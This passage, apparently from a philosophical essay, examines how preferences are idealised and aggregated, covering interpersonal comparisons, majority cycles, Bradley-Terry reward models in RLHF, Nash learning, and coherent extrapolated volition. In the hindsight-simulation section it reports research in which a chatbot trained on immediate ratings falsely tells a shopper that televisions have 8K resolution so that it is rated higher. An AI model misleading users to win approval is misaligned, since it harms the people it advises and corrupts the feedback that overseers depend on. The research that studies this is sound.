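Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how large each person's weight should be. The weights mean nothing until the utilities have a common unit, as with Pettigrew's averages of one person's selves. Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights by looking beyond the options on offer, but it assumes that each person has an extreme alternative outside those options that is comparable with other people's.

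Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish *level comparisons*, which are claims that one person is better off than another, from *unit comparisons*, which are claims that one person gains more from some change than another person loses. For example, a donor loses less by giving $5 to buy a mosquito net than a child at risk of malaria can expect to gain from the net. A weighted sum requires unit comparisons. Greaves and Lederman think it obvious that some comparisons of both kinds are true, but these truths are hard to explain in a preference-based theory, because it starts with a separate ranking for each person.

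Harsanyi's solution was to consider people's preferences about being one another. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena can also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Economists call this an *extended preference*. If she also has preferences between lotteries over such alternatives, her utilities put both people's meals on one scale. Harsanyi thought that people form these preferences by imagining themselves in another person's position, and that everyone would ultimately agree on them.

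Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, finds two faults in this account. Makena may be unable to have some of Laurence's characteristics without becoming someone else, so she cannot fully put herself in his place. She may also prefer one life to another for reasons unrelated to well-being. For example, she might rather be an honest pauper than a happy swindler because she thinks swindling is wrong. Adler replaces empathy with sympathy, so a spectator asks what she would want for each person if she cared about that person. He also allows sympathetic spectators to disagree.

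Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences make better sense than Adler suggests. Since people can prefer things they know will not happen, Makena can prefer being Laurence even though she knows she is Makena. They object that Adler's account relies partly on spectators' beliefs about who is better off. A preference-based theory is supposed to explain what makes such beliefs true, so it cannot use them as its starting point.

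But they also reject Harsanyi's claim that everyone would agree, since it seems that people could be rational and fully informed and still have different extended preferences. They argue that any theory built on extended preferences will either conflict with people's preferences about their own lives, leave a vast number of comparisons between people unresolved, or make preferences and well-being depend on each other with no independent foundation.

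The first two problems both arise in the restaurant example. Suppose Makena would rather be Laurence eating meat than Laurence eating fish, even though Laurence prefers fish. If her preference counts, the theory may imply that meat is better for him. If only preferences that all spectators share count, the theory cannot rank the two meals for him. Requiring Makena to defer to Laurence about his own meals would settle which is better for him, but not how his enjoyment of fish compares with her enjoyment of meat.

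Idealisation makes extended preferences harder to obtain. A spectator informed about every option would need to know what every life would be like for every person, which adds to the difficulties that Sobel and Rosati found with one person's possible lives. A pairwise spectator would need to know only two lives at a time, but her comparisons between people could also form cycles.

Greaves and Lederman suggest that comparing the structure of people's own preferences may be more promising. A simple version would give each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. This provides a common unit, but it implies that someone choosing between two pleasant holidays has as much at stake as someone choosing between treatment and death.

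### Idealising separately or together

So far, each person's preferences have been idealised separately and then combined. The alternative is to let people inform and influence one another first. The example of the siblings' house shows how much this can matter.

Separate idealisation gave the siblings the three rankings in the first table, which produce a majority cycle. Conversation could remove the cycle without making them agree. The economist Duncan Black showed that an odd number of voters cannot produce a majority cycle if their preferences are *single-peaked*. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along one line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that Condorcet's three rankings are not single-peaked on any line.

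Suppose the siblings discuss how much money each option would raise. Renting out the house raises more than keeping it and less than selling it, so they come to see it as a compromise. Chloe still wants to sell but now prefers renting to keeping. The preferences are then single-peaked, and renting beats both other options. If the siblings discuss something else, a different option may end up in the middle.

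| What they discuss | Option in the middle | Who changes their ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| money raised | rent out | Chloe, to sell, rent, keep | rent out |
| dealings with strangers | sell | Ana, to keep, sell, rent | sell |
| work involved | keep | Ben, to rent, keep, sell | keep |

In each case, one sibling swaps their second and third choices and nobody changes their favourite. Any of the three options can therefore win, depending on the topic of the conversation.

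Influence can also act as a hidden weight. Suppose that the siblings' first, second and third choices have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 on a common scale, so that every option totals 3. Ana then persuades Ben and Chloe to move a quarter of the way towards her utilities, while hers stay the same. The totals become 3.75 for keeping, 3 for renting and 2.25 for selling. We would get the same totals by skipping the conversation and giving Ana a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.75 each. With this kind of averaging, the conversation is guaranteed to preserve the totals only if everyone has the same total influence, including their influence on themselves.

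Idealising people separately assumes that each person's informed preferences do not depend on anyone else's. This may be false in a family. For example, Ana might want whatever Ben would want once informed, while Ben wants whatever would free him from Ana, so neither person's preferences can be worked out without first knowing the other's. Separate idealisation also leaves the rule for combining preferences to resolve all remaining disagreement, so the choice of rule needs a defence.

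Idealising people together presupposes a fair conversation. Someone has to specify who talks to whom, about what and for how long, and to distinguish learning from giving in. If Ana persuades the others by telling them that the roof needs replacing, separate idealisation would already have given them that fact. If she persuades them because she is the eldest, her influence seems like a distortion. It is harder to classify a case where Chloe already knows that Ana loves the house, but cares about this much more after hearing Ana talk about it. Theorists who count this change as an improvement need the conversation, or something that affects Chloe in the same way, while those who count it as pressure have a reason to idealise the siblings separately.

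## Learning a reward function from pairwise comparisons

Developers of AI chatbots already combine people's pairwise choices on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person chooses the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second program that scores every answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Because the reward model gives each answer a single score, its ranking cannot contain cycles, even if people's choices do.

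### One scale for every answer

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the probability that a person chooses x over y is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

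In this model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing x over y is r(x) − r(y), so log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time (odds of 7 to 3) and choose B over C equally often. The odds of choosing A over C must then be 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. This prediction requires no data comparing A with C, because the model places all the options on a single scale.

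Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, with the same amount of data on each pair. Developers look for the scores that make these choices most probable. With those scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and 30% of those with C, so it wins half overall, as do B and C. Only equal scores meet this condition, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if people were indifferent between the three answers.

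The result changes if some pairs appear more often in the data than others, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The last column of this table gives the best fit when the data contain ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of any other pair.

| Comparison | People's choices | Prediction from equal data | Prediction from unequal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 67% |
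| B over C | 70% | 50% | 41% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 41% |

A now has the highest score, followed by C and then B. A chatbot trained to get the highest score will always answer A, although 70% of people prefer C to A. Whoever decides which answers people compare most often can therefore decide which one wins.

With equal data on every pair, rewards rank answers by their average win rates. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that the Borda count gives the same ranking. Rewards can therefore go against the majority even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example with four options, two people out of three preferred A to every rival, but the Borda count chose B, and a reward model would too. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) objects that RLHF violates majority rule. One could defend choosing B on the grounds that nobody ranks it last, but few developers are likely to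 have meant to take a side in this dispute when they chose a statistical model.

Some scores do agree with every majority in this example, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such scores exist unless the majority preferences contain a cycle. It also proves that if at least three people rank the answers at random in a certain way, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But a large collection contains a vast number of sets of three answers that could form a cycle, and a single cycle among poor answers would do little harm.

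Each person reads only two answers, and the overall ranking comes from fitting a reward function to their choices. The result puts every answer on a single scale, but nobody has considered all the answers together, as global idealisation would require. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the fitting averages out the cycle without any evidence of what someone who knew all three answers would prefer.

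### Keeping the comparisons

A *general preference model* takes two answers together and estimates how often people would choose the first. It doesn't give either answer a separate score, so it can represent the 70% cycle exactly. Developers still need a rule for choosing the chatbot's answer, since every answer in the cycle loses to another.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed treating this as a game between two chatbots, where each gives an answer and the one whose answer people prefer wins. They train the chatbot towards a *Nash equilibrium* of this game, which is a strategy that no rival can beat more than half the time. In the 70% cycle, a chatbot that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C. A chatbot that gives each answer a third of the time does no worse than break even on average against any rival. For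 example, against a rival that always answers A, it ties when it answers A, wins 30% of the time when it answers B and wins 70% of the time when it answers C, which averages 50% if a tie counts as half a win.

Voting theorists had already studied this solution as *maximal lotteries*. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which 100 delegates choose a budget. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery picks C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth of the time each. In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The lottery always picks the *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other by majority, if one exists.

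Brandl and Brandt show that this approach gets around Arrow's theorem. They allow the group to choose lotteries and do not require its preferences to be transitive. They also assume that a person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give her the option she likes better. Under these assumptions, only one rule treats everyone alike and satisfies Arrow's independence and Pareto conditions, and that rule selects maximal lotteries.

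Equilibrium methods also react less to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people, each with one firm preference. The first group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Everyone is otherwise indifferent. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model scores answer 1 highest and the chatbot always gives it. If the first group is slightly larger, the chatbot always gives answer 2. The equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases.

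This is an attractive compromise when a cycle comes from people who want different things, but less so when it comes from what each judge doesn't know. The pairwise selves of the woman with three possible lives preferred A to B by 2 points, B to C by 1 and C to A by 3. If we treat these margins as the payoffs of the game, the equilibrium picks B half the time, C a third of the time and A a sixth of the time. Yet the self who knew about all three lives put C first. The method takes the margins as given, so it can't correct for what the pairwise selves overlooked.

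### Success and failure in training

Developers often train a chatbot in rounds, collecting new comparisons of its current answers each time. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that a cycle in people's preferences can stop this process from settling. Once the chatbot mostly answers A, people's choices push it towards C, then towards B, and then back to A. The paper suggests making each round respond less strongly to people's choices, drawing fewer of the compared answers from the current chatbot, or keeping the chatbot closer to a fixed earlier version. The method of Munos and colleagues has a similar safeguard. In a simplified setting, it provably converges to the equilibrium of a game modified slightly to keep the chatbot near its starting point.

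General preference models do not always learn cycles either. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested them on artificial data built from answers that already had ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. For each set of three answers, the experimenters judged each pair on a different quality, so that the preferences formed a cycle. They then added a fourth answer that beat the other three on every quality used. Both models first learned to recognise this best answer, which settled three of the six pairs. The models still had to guess the other three, so their accuracy rose from 50% to 75%. The paper's own model, which represents the transitive and cyclic parts of the preferences separately, then learned the cycle, but a general preference model that described each answer with only two numbers did not.

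*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) also tested its general preference model on cycles that the experimenters created by changing the criterion from pair to pair. Such tests show that a program can learn a cycle when there is one, but they don't measure how often people's choices contain one.

### How common the cycles are

The largest set of human choices gives little sign that cycles matter much. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models. The Bradley-Terry model failed mainly by underestimating how often people prefer the stronger of two closely related models. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive contests, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest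 that closely related models share most of their features, so people compare them on the few details that differ.

They corrected for this by multiplying the difference between two models' scores by a factor that depends on how closely the models are related. For two versions of the same model the factor is 1.37, which turns a predicted 70% into 76%. The factor is always positive, so it never changes which model is predicted to win, and so the corrected predictions cannot form a cycle. The correction barely altered the order of the leaderboard, and general preference models, which allow cycles, predicted new votes hardly any better than single scores. However, the Arena scores average over many prompts, which could hide cycles among answers to a single prompt.

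*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found three early models in the Arena data whose majority results form a cycle, violating transitivity. One cycle among many sets of three models could easily be due to chance. The data also contained a Condorcet winner, so the cycle did not affect which model was best.

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people, and these judges sometimes choose in cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three models from 2024 and 2025 to compare long answers to questions. GPT-4o's choices violated transitivity in 4.7% of the testable sets of three answers, Llama 4's in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5's in 15.3%. Tossing a coin for every comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so the last two figures are high. Changing the instructions may not help much, since *ELSPR* (2025) cites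 an earlier trial in which six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

Jahan and colleagues also assembled 1.3 million human preferences, but these can't be used to estimate a comparable rate of intransitivity in humans. Nearly all come from discussion sites such as Reddit, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score, and preferences derived from scores in this way must be transitive.

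In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for the cause of inconsistency in seven smaller language models. Each model chose repeatedly between every pair of 50 items in four tasks, including one about which of two people a runaway car should hit. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

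Their statistical test used a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, it should choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Choices based on a single scale with independent random errors satisfy this condition, but nearly all the models' choices violated it, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. Choices can violate the condition without forming a cycle. For example, a model that chooses x over y 65% of the time, y over z 55% and x over z 60% violates it with a transitive pattern, and the near-copies in Bakshi and colleagues' data could produce such numbers.

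Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model switches between several transitive rankings, as Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people. They estimate that the number of rankings required to explain a model's answers to the car dilemmas ranges from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with two or three for people's answers. They suggest that the rankings reflect the conflicting values of the many people who wrote the training text. But explaining OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of American cities by population took about five rankings, while explaining its answers to the car dilemmas took only two or three. City populations have one correct order, so at least some of these rankings must be patterns of error rather than values.

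Pairwise data may be unable to settle such questions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that choices between two answers cannot reveal what types of people made them, however much data there is, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Chawla and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model with added noise. On artificial data, their method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, which casts some doubt on the highest estimates.

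### Short questions about unfamiliar cases

The people in these datasets choose based on whatever they happen to know. Several researchers have tried to get better-informed choices, and their methods resemble idealisation to different degrees.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from *partial preferences*, which exist within a person's mental picture of a situation and usually compare two possibilities in one respect. For example, someone might prefer being rich to being poor if everything else stayed the same. Such preferences can easily conflict. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, for instance, a person might judge that no object of merely sentimental value is worth a human life. She might also think of the millions who have worshipped a relic, and judge that saving it would be well worth one life or ten.

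People have few of these preferences in mind at any moment, so Armstrong proposes to find the rest with *one-step hypotheticals*. These are questions or events that would make a person imagine a situation and judge it, such as asking whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe. *One-step hypothetical preferences* calls this a "minimum extrapolation" and the first tentative step of CEV. The aim is to learn what a person would think on meeting a new problem, without supposing that she is cleverer. Each hypothetical must be short and the first in its period, perhaps a week, so that the process changes her as little as possible.

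This is close to pairwise idealisation, since every question starts from the person as she is now, but it gives her far less information. According to the post, the answers are likely to contradict one another more often than answers to everyday questions do. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone how much she would pay for a small violin. Her answers depend on the time of day and on whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. One could average her answers, give extra weight to the evening ones because there are fewer of them, or ask whether she really cares about handmade things.

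Armstrong's overall plan then extends each partial preference to all situations, weights it and adds the results into one utility function. As with Pettigrew's averages, the result depends on the weights and on finding a common unit. The violin prices are invented and the posts report no experiment. Armstrong also admits that a real questioner could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude changed. A commenter replies that opinions usually improve with thought, so the later answers may be the ones to trust. The reply has some force, because a method that avoids changing a person teaches her little.

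### Choosing after seeing the consequences

Another approach shows people what would happen if they followed an AI's advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that a person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and a chatbot can earn a higher rating by making her too optimistic. In one of their examples, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claims that two of the models on sale have it. Their alternative, *hindsight simulation*, uses a language model to simulate what the shopper buys and whether it meets her needs before asking for her judgment. The simulation can use the facts about the products rather than the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading her.

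During training, another language model played the shopper and chose one conversation from each pair. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try the finished chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. They scored the benefit to each shopper as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that did not meet the requirement, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, depending on the price.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
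|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good until shoppers saw the outcomes. This is strong evidence that a little information about consequences can improve people's choices, at least in simple cases. But the experimenters told each shopper what she needed, so hindsight could correct only her beliefs about the products, just as telling Fred which box holds the diamond corrects only his beliefs about the boxes. Choosing a career is harder, because the consequences may change what a person wants.

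Hindsight simulation idealises preferences pair by pair, since the judge sees simulated outcomes of the two conversations she is comparing. Training then fits all her choices to a single scale, as usual. If each pair of outcomes drew her attention to different values, she could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Liang and colleagues measured satisfaction, benefit and regret, which would not reveal such a cycle.

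### Letting the judge find out more

A judge could also gather information herself before choosing, by checking sources, questioning the AI or reading another AI's criticism of each answer. Questioning the AI helps only if its answers are reliable. Liang and colleagues' participants could question their chatbot in a limited way, about the feature they needed and the price. Those whose chatbot had learned from immediate feedback still ended up worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

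Whether this counts as pairwise or global idealisation depends on what the judge looks up. If she investigates only the two answers in front of her, she may learn different things for each pair, which is how the woman's three informed selves came to disagree. If every judge first receives the same file on all the answers, the comparisons come closer to a single informed view, though the file soon becomes too long to read.

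Giving judges the same standards is easier than giving them the same facts. Jahan and colleagues gave GPT-4o definitions of nine qualities of a good answer, such as completeness and coherence, for every comparison. Its agreement with human choices rose only from 69.4% to 69.8%. A simple formula that scored each answer by a weighted total of the nine qualities reached 68.3%, and rankings based on such totals can never form a cycle. But about 70% of the choices in their sample were derived from the discussion sites' scores, which favours a method that assumes a single scale.

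An experiment could test whether extra information makes pairwise and global idealisation diverge. Judges would research answers A and B and choose between them, then research a third answer, C, and choose between A and B again. A control group would spend the same time rereading A and B, because people sometimes change their minds anyway. If the first group reversed its choices more often than the control group, this would suggest that learning about C changed some judges' preferences between A and B. A reward model trained on the first round of choices would then be learning something different from what better-informed judges want.

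## What coherent extrapolated volition needs from an idealised preference

Developers fit reward models to the choices people make with the knowledge they have now. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would instead have an AI act on what people would want after learning and thinking much more. Idealisation has to settle far more preferences to produce a complete ranking of possible futures than to produce a list of futures to avoid. Cycles and disagreements in those preferences would therefore damage the proposal more if the AI needed a complete ranking.

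### What the AI has to work out

Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from her *volition*, which is what she would want under better conditions. In the example of the diamond, Fred decides on box A but his volition is for box B. An AI cannot look up anybody's volition, so it needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*, that takes a model of someone's mind and estimates what that person would want. For CEV, the procedure asks what people would want under four conditions:

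- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for the right box.
- **They thought faster,** which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Suppose Fred wants to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.
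- **They had grown up farther together.** The AI models how people would influence one another, as well as what each would conclude alone.

The AI acts only on those resulting wishes that *converge* and *cohere*. Wishes converge if humanity's possible paths of development lead to similar ones. They cohere if different people's wishes support one another instead of getting in each other's way. In "coherent extrapolated volition", "coherent" describes agreement between people, not the absence of cycles in one person's preferences.

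People's extrapolated wishes also govern the procedure itself. Fred might want the AI to ignore his hatred, and humanity might want to replace the whole procedure. Yudkowsky therefore calls CEV an *initial dynamic*, meant to find out what people would want in its place. *What I Think, If Not Why* gives a shorter version, in which the AI superposes all the states of settled reflection that humanity could reach and writes whatever new code has the most coherent support among them.

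Arbital's later reference page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, restates the conditions, which are that people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The page recommends CEV only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal, and suggests that a developer's first AI should carry out more limited tasks.

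### Where people's wishes conflict

Yudkowsky describes three things that make a person's volition hard to act on. *Spread* is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that she will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would not want the banana if she got it but would complain indignantly if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to her present self. She would readily agree with a short-distance volition, need a long education to accept a medium-distance one, and find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

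Coherence is strong agreement between many people's wishes, provided those wishes have little spread or muddle and meet no strong opposition. It differs from majority rule because a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference among 60%.

The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could follow. That chance may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Before publishing the essay, he moved these rules out of the initial dynamic because they might make it too hard for people to replace a bad procedure, though he thought they might still belong there.

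Where wishes don't converge, the AI leaves options open and waits for people to decide. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". In Arbital's example of partial agreement, people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should stop the machine and not interfere with the toppings.

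Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove many disagreements, because they come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that goodwill adds up across a population while hatred cancels out, because hostile groups have conflicting wishes and people who love everyone have compatible ones. These arguments give reason to hope for agreement but aren't evidence of it, and they don't apply to the two selves who hold opposite ideals of marriage after learning all the same facts.

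If the first procedure finds no coherence, programmers could try another. Arbital warns that if they tried a dozen, the one that passed would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see. If each faulty procedure had a 5% chance of producing a result that looks coherent, the chance that at least one would fool the programmers would be 14% after three independent attempts and 56% after sixteen. Yudkowsky would allow a small search that varies only how far to extrapolate and which of two orders to follow. The search would accept an adequate answer rather than look for the most coherent one.

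### Pairwise, global or neither

Neither text distinguishes pairwise from global idealisation, and the example of Fred's two boxes fits both. Other passages suggest global information. Asked how extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky described approximating the result of upgrading a whole mind by inserting new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what she believed after fifty years of growing up. All of this happens to one person, who is not returned to her starting point before each new comparison. Arbital goes further by supposing that people know everything the AI knows, which would presumably include every future it could bring about.

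But the global definition also requires a single self who ranks the options, and CEV does not. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI models a range of extrapolated selves, so CEV already includes the disagreement between selves that Sobel raised as an objection. The AI also doesn't have to establish what any one person would choose. It might conclude with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposal, and Yudkowsky thinks an estimate like this might be enough for "emergency first aid". A self could also know what the AI knows without knowing what each life is like to live, which critics of full-information accounts think an informed self must know.

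Circular preferences appear only as a problem to solve. Arbital considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The page lists several ways to help her:

- give her whatever she would pick if she had to choose from all three at once;
- measure which she would enjoy most, and offer her that;
- let her choose, and concentrate on making sure that the pizza is not poisonous;
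- work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences were circular, and use one of the other methods if her answer depends heavily on how someone explained this to her.

The first method replaces her pairwise verdicts with a choice from the full set, as the global definition would. The last extrapolates her preferences and tests for the effects of presentation. The methods can disagree, since she might pick mushrooms when offered all three, enjoy onions most and ask for pineapple once she knew about the cycle. The page does not rank the first three methods, though a ranking would matter far more for the future of a civilisation than for a pizza.

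A cycle also fits Yudkowsky's definition of muddle, which covers inconsistency in general. In the unanimous cycle about the house, the three siblings agree about every pair, but each of them is muddled, so under CEV their agreement does not count as coherence and the AI should not interfere. That seems right as long as the siblings can decide for themselves. But if nobody acts, they keep the house by default, even though all three would rather sell it.

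### A ranking, a best option or a list of exclusions

An AI that has to weigh risks between many possible futures needs a full ranking of them and a measure of how much better one is than another. An AI that has to bring about one future needs to know only which is best. For an AI that gives emergency help and leaves the rest to people, a list of futures to rule out may be enough. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to do something like the last of these.

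| What the AI needs | Pairwise verdicts that contain a cycle | All-informed selves who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A full ranking | They can rank groups of options, but not the options within a cycle. | They can supply a ranking with gaps. |
| The best option | They identify one unless the cycle is at the top. | They identify one only if they all put it first. |
| A list of exclusions | They can exclude whatever is worse than a fixed benchmark. | They can exclude whatever enough of them reject. |

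If the pizza eater likes a poisoned pizza less than any of the other three, her verdicts still put all three above it, even though they cannot order the three toppings. More generally, in any finite set where every pair has a strict verdict, we can put two options in the same group whenever some cycle contains them both, and the groups then form a ranking. If each of two groups had a member that beat some member of the other, a cycle would run through both, and they would be a single group.

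This does not help when a cycle contains both good and terrible options, as Temkin's series of pains may do. Imagine seven futures numbered 0 to 6, where 0 is the present and each later one offers much more comfort and slightly less control over one's own life. Any self informed about two neighbouring futures prefers the later one, because the loss of control seems small. The self informed about 0 and 6 much prefers the present, because she sees that people in future 6 control nothing. These preferences form a cycle through all seven futures, so the grouping rules out none of them.

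A simpler test does exclude future 6. The AI compares each future with the present and rejects any that is worse. With 1,000 alternatives to the present, this takes 1,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 500,500. The results cannot form a cycle, because no two alternatives are compared with each other. The test therefore suits pairwise idealisation, though neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital proposes it.

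The choice of benchmark still matters, since future 6 would pass if the benchmark were future 5. An AI that moved people to future 1, made that the new benchmark and repeated the test would get approval for every step and end at future 6. To avoid this, it would have to keep comparing futures with the original present. CEV faces a similar danger because each version of the procedure can choose the next. Yudkowsky says the AI should track the growing distance from people's current selves as it repeats the process, which could be a similar safeguard.

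All-informed selves can also exclude options when they disagree. The three informed selves of the woman choosing a career do not agree on a best career, but they all prefer translating to farming, which rules out farming. If each self's preferences are transitive, the preferences they all share cannot form a cycle, so at least one option always remains.

However, all three selves might think farming would be a good life and merely prefer translating. To prevent disasters, the AI has to know which options the selves would reject outright, and how many rejections should rule an option out. If every self has to object, a single eccentric self can keep a terrible option available. If one objection is enough, very few options may remain. For example, if each of 20 selves independently objected to 5% of the options, about 36% would draw no objections. With 100 selves, fewer than 1% would. Real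 informed selves would share many of their objections, so more options would remain, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

Arbital describes a yes-or-no check of this kind on the whole of CEV. It is meant for a case where 90% of people would, even after extrapolation, accept a world where they could create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would separately extrapolate the people who contributed to the project and let their extrapolated selves approve or reject the result, but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others if they had unchecked power. A second rejection would shut the AI down. The extrapolated contributors need only agree on whether an outcome is too horrible to allow, but the check gives the contributors a power nobody else has.

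### A parliament for one person

An AI may have to work out what individuals want before it can combine their wishes, in which case Sobel's objections threaten CEV too. crazy88 and their co-author argue that personal CEV is less vulnerable than ideal-advisor theories. Those theories define what is valuable for a person, so, they argue, the theories must give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case. Personal CEV is a way for an AI to find out what is valuable for a person, and it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

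This distinction changes what a cycle would show. If three thermometers give inconsistent readings, at least one is wrong, but the room still has a temperature. Similarly, an AI trying to discover what is valuable for someone could treat a cycle as measurement error and try to correct it, perhaps with a method like HodgeRank. This requires that there be a fact to measure. Arbital presents CEV alongside a theory of ethics on which asking what is right means asking what an idealised version of oneself would want. If that theory is correct, there is no separate fact to check the idealised wishes against. A developer can use CEV without accepting the theory, but then needs another account of what the AI is trying to discover.

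The claim about ambiguity is also debatable. A definition can leave some cases undecided, as the example of "bald" showed, but an AI must do something in every case, even if it only waits.

To show that personal CEV can avoid most of Sobel's objections, crazy88 and their co-author adapt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another.

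According to the post, this avoids three of Sobel's four objections. Voting and trading turn many voices into one decision. The two objections to amnesia do not apply, because no member has to live a series of lives. The fourth objection remains, since the members might still think the actual person would be better off dead.

The parliament avoids amnesia, but according to the post, if some lives can be judged only by living them, no member can compare her own life with all the others. Suppose the members are a nurse, a translator and a farmer, and each loves her work and votes for it. None of them knows whether she would have loved another career more, and she cannot find out by trading votes. Each is in effect a self informed about one life, so she knows less than a pairwise self does. A member who had lived two lives could compare them, but the AI would have to stop the first life from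 affecting her experience of the second, which is the problem amnesia was introduced to solve.

The post concedes that this gap might be fatal to a definition of value. Its effect on CEV depends on whether the members together know enough to produce a good result, which probably varies with the question. Members who had each lived one life could agree that the actual person should not drink bleach, but they would be much less reliable on whether she should become a nurse.

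The outcome also depends on which members the AI appoints. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to what the post calls "a vote by the mad". Even sane members could have rankings like the siblings', which would make their majority votes cycle. A commenter asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people accept one as the final answer to conflicts between people. A parliament may still be a reasonable source of advice. The post's defence is that its writers would feel better informed about their values if they knew how their parliaments had voted.

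### A judge with a single utility function

Yudkowsky began his reply in the comments on crazy88's post with a comparison to chess. Telling a chess program to make good moves gives it nothing to compute. If programmers define exactly what counts as winning, they also define perfect play and can look for ways to approximate it, even though no computer could search every possible game. Yudkowsky wants a definition of beneficial action that an AI can approximate in the same way.

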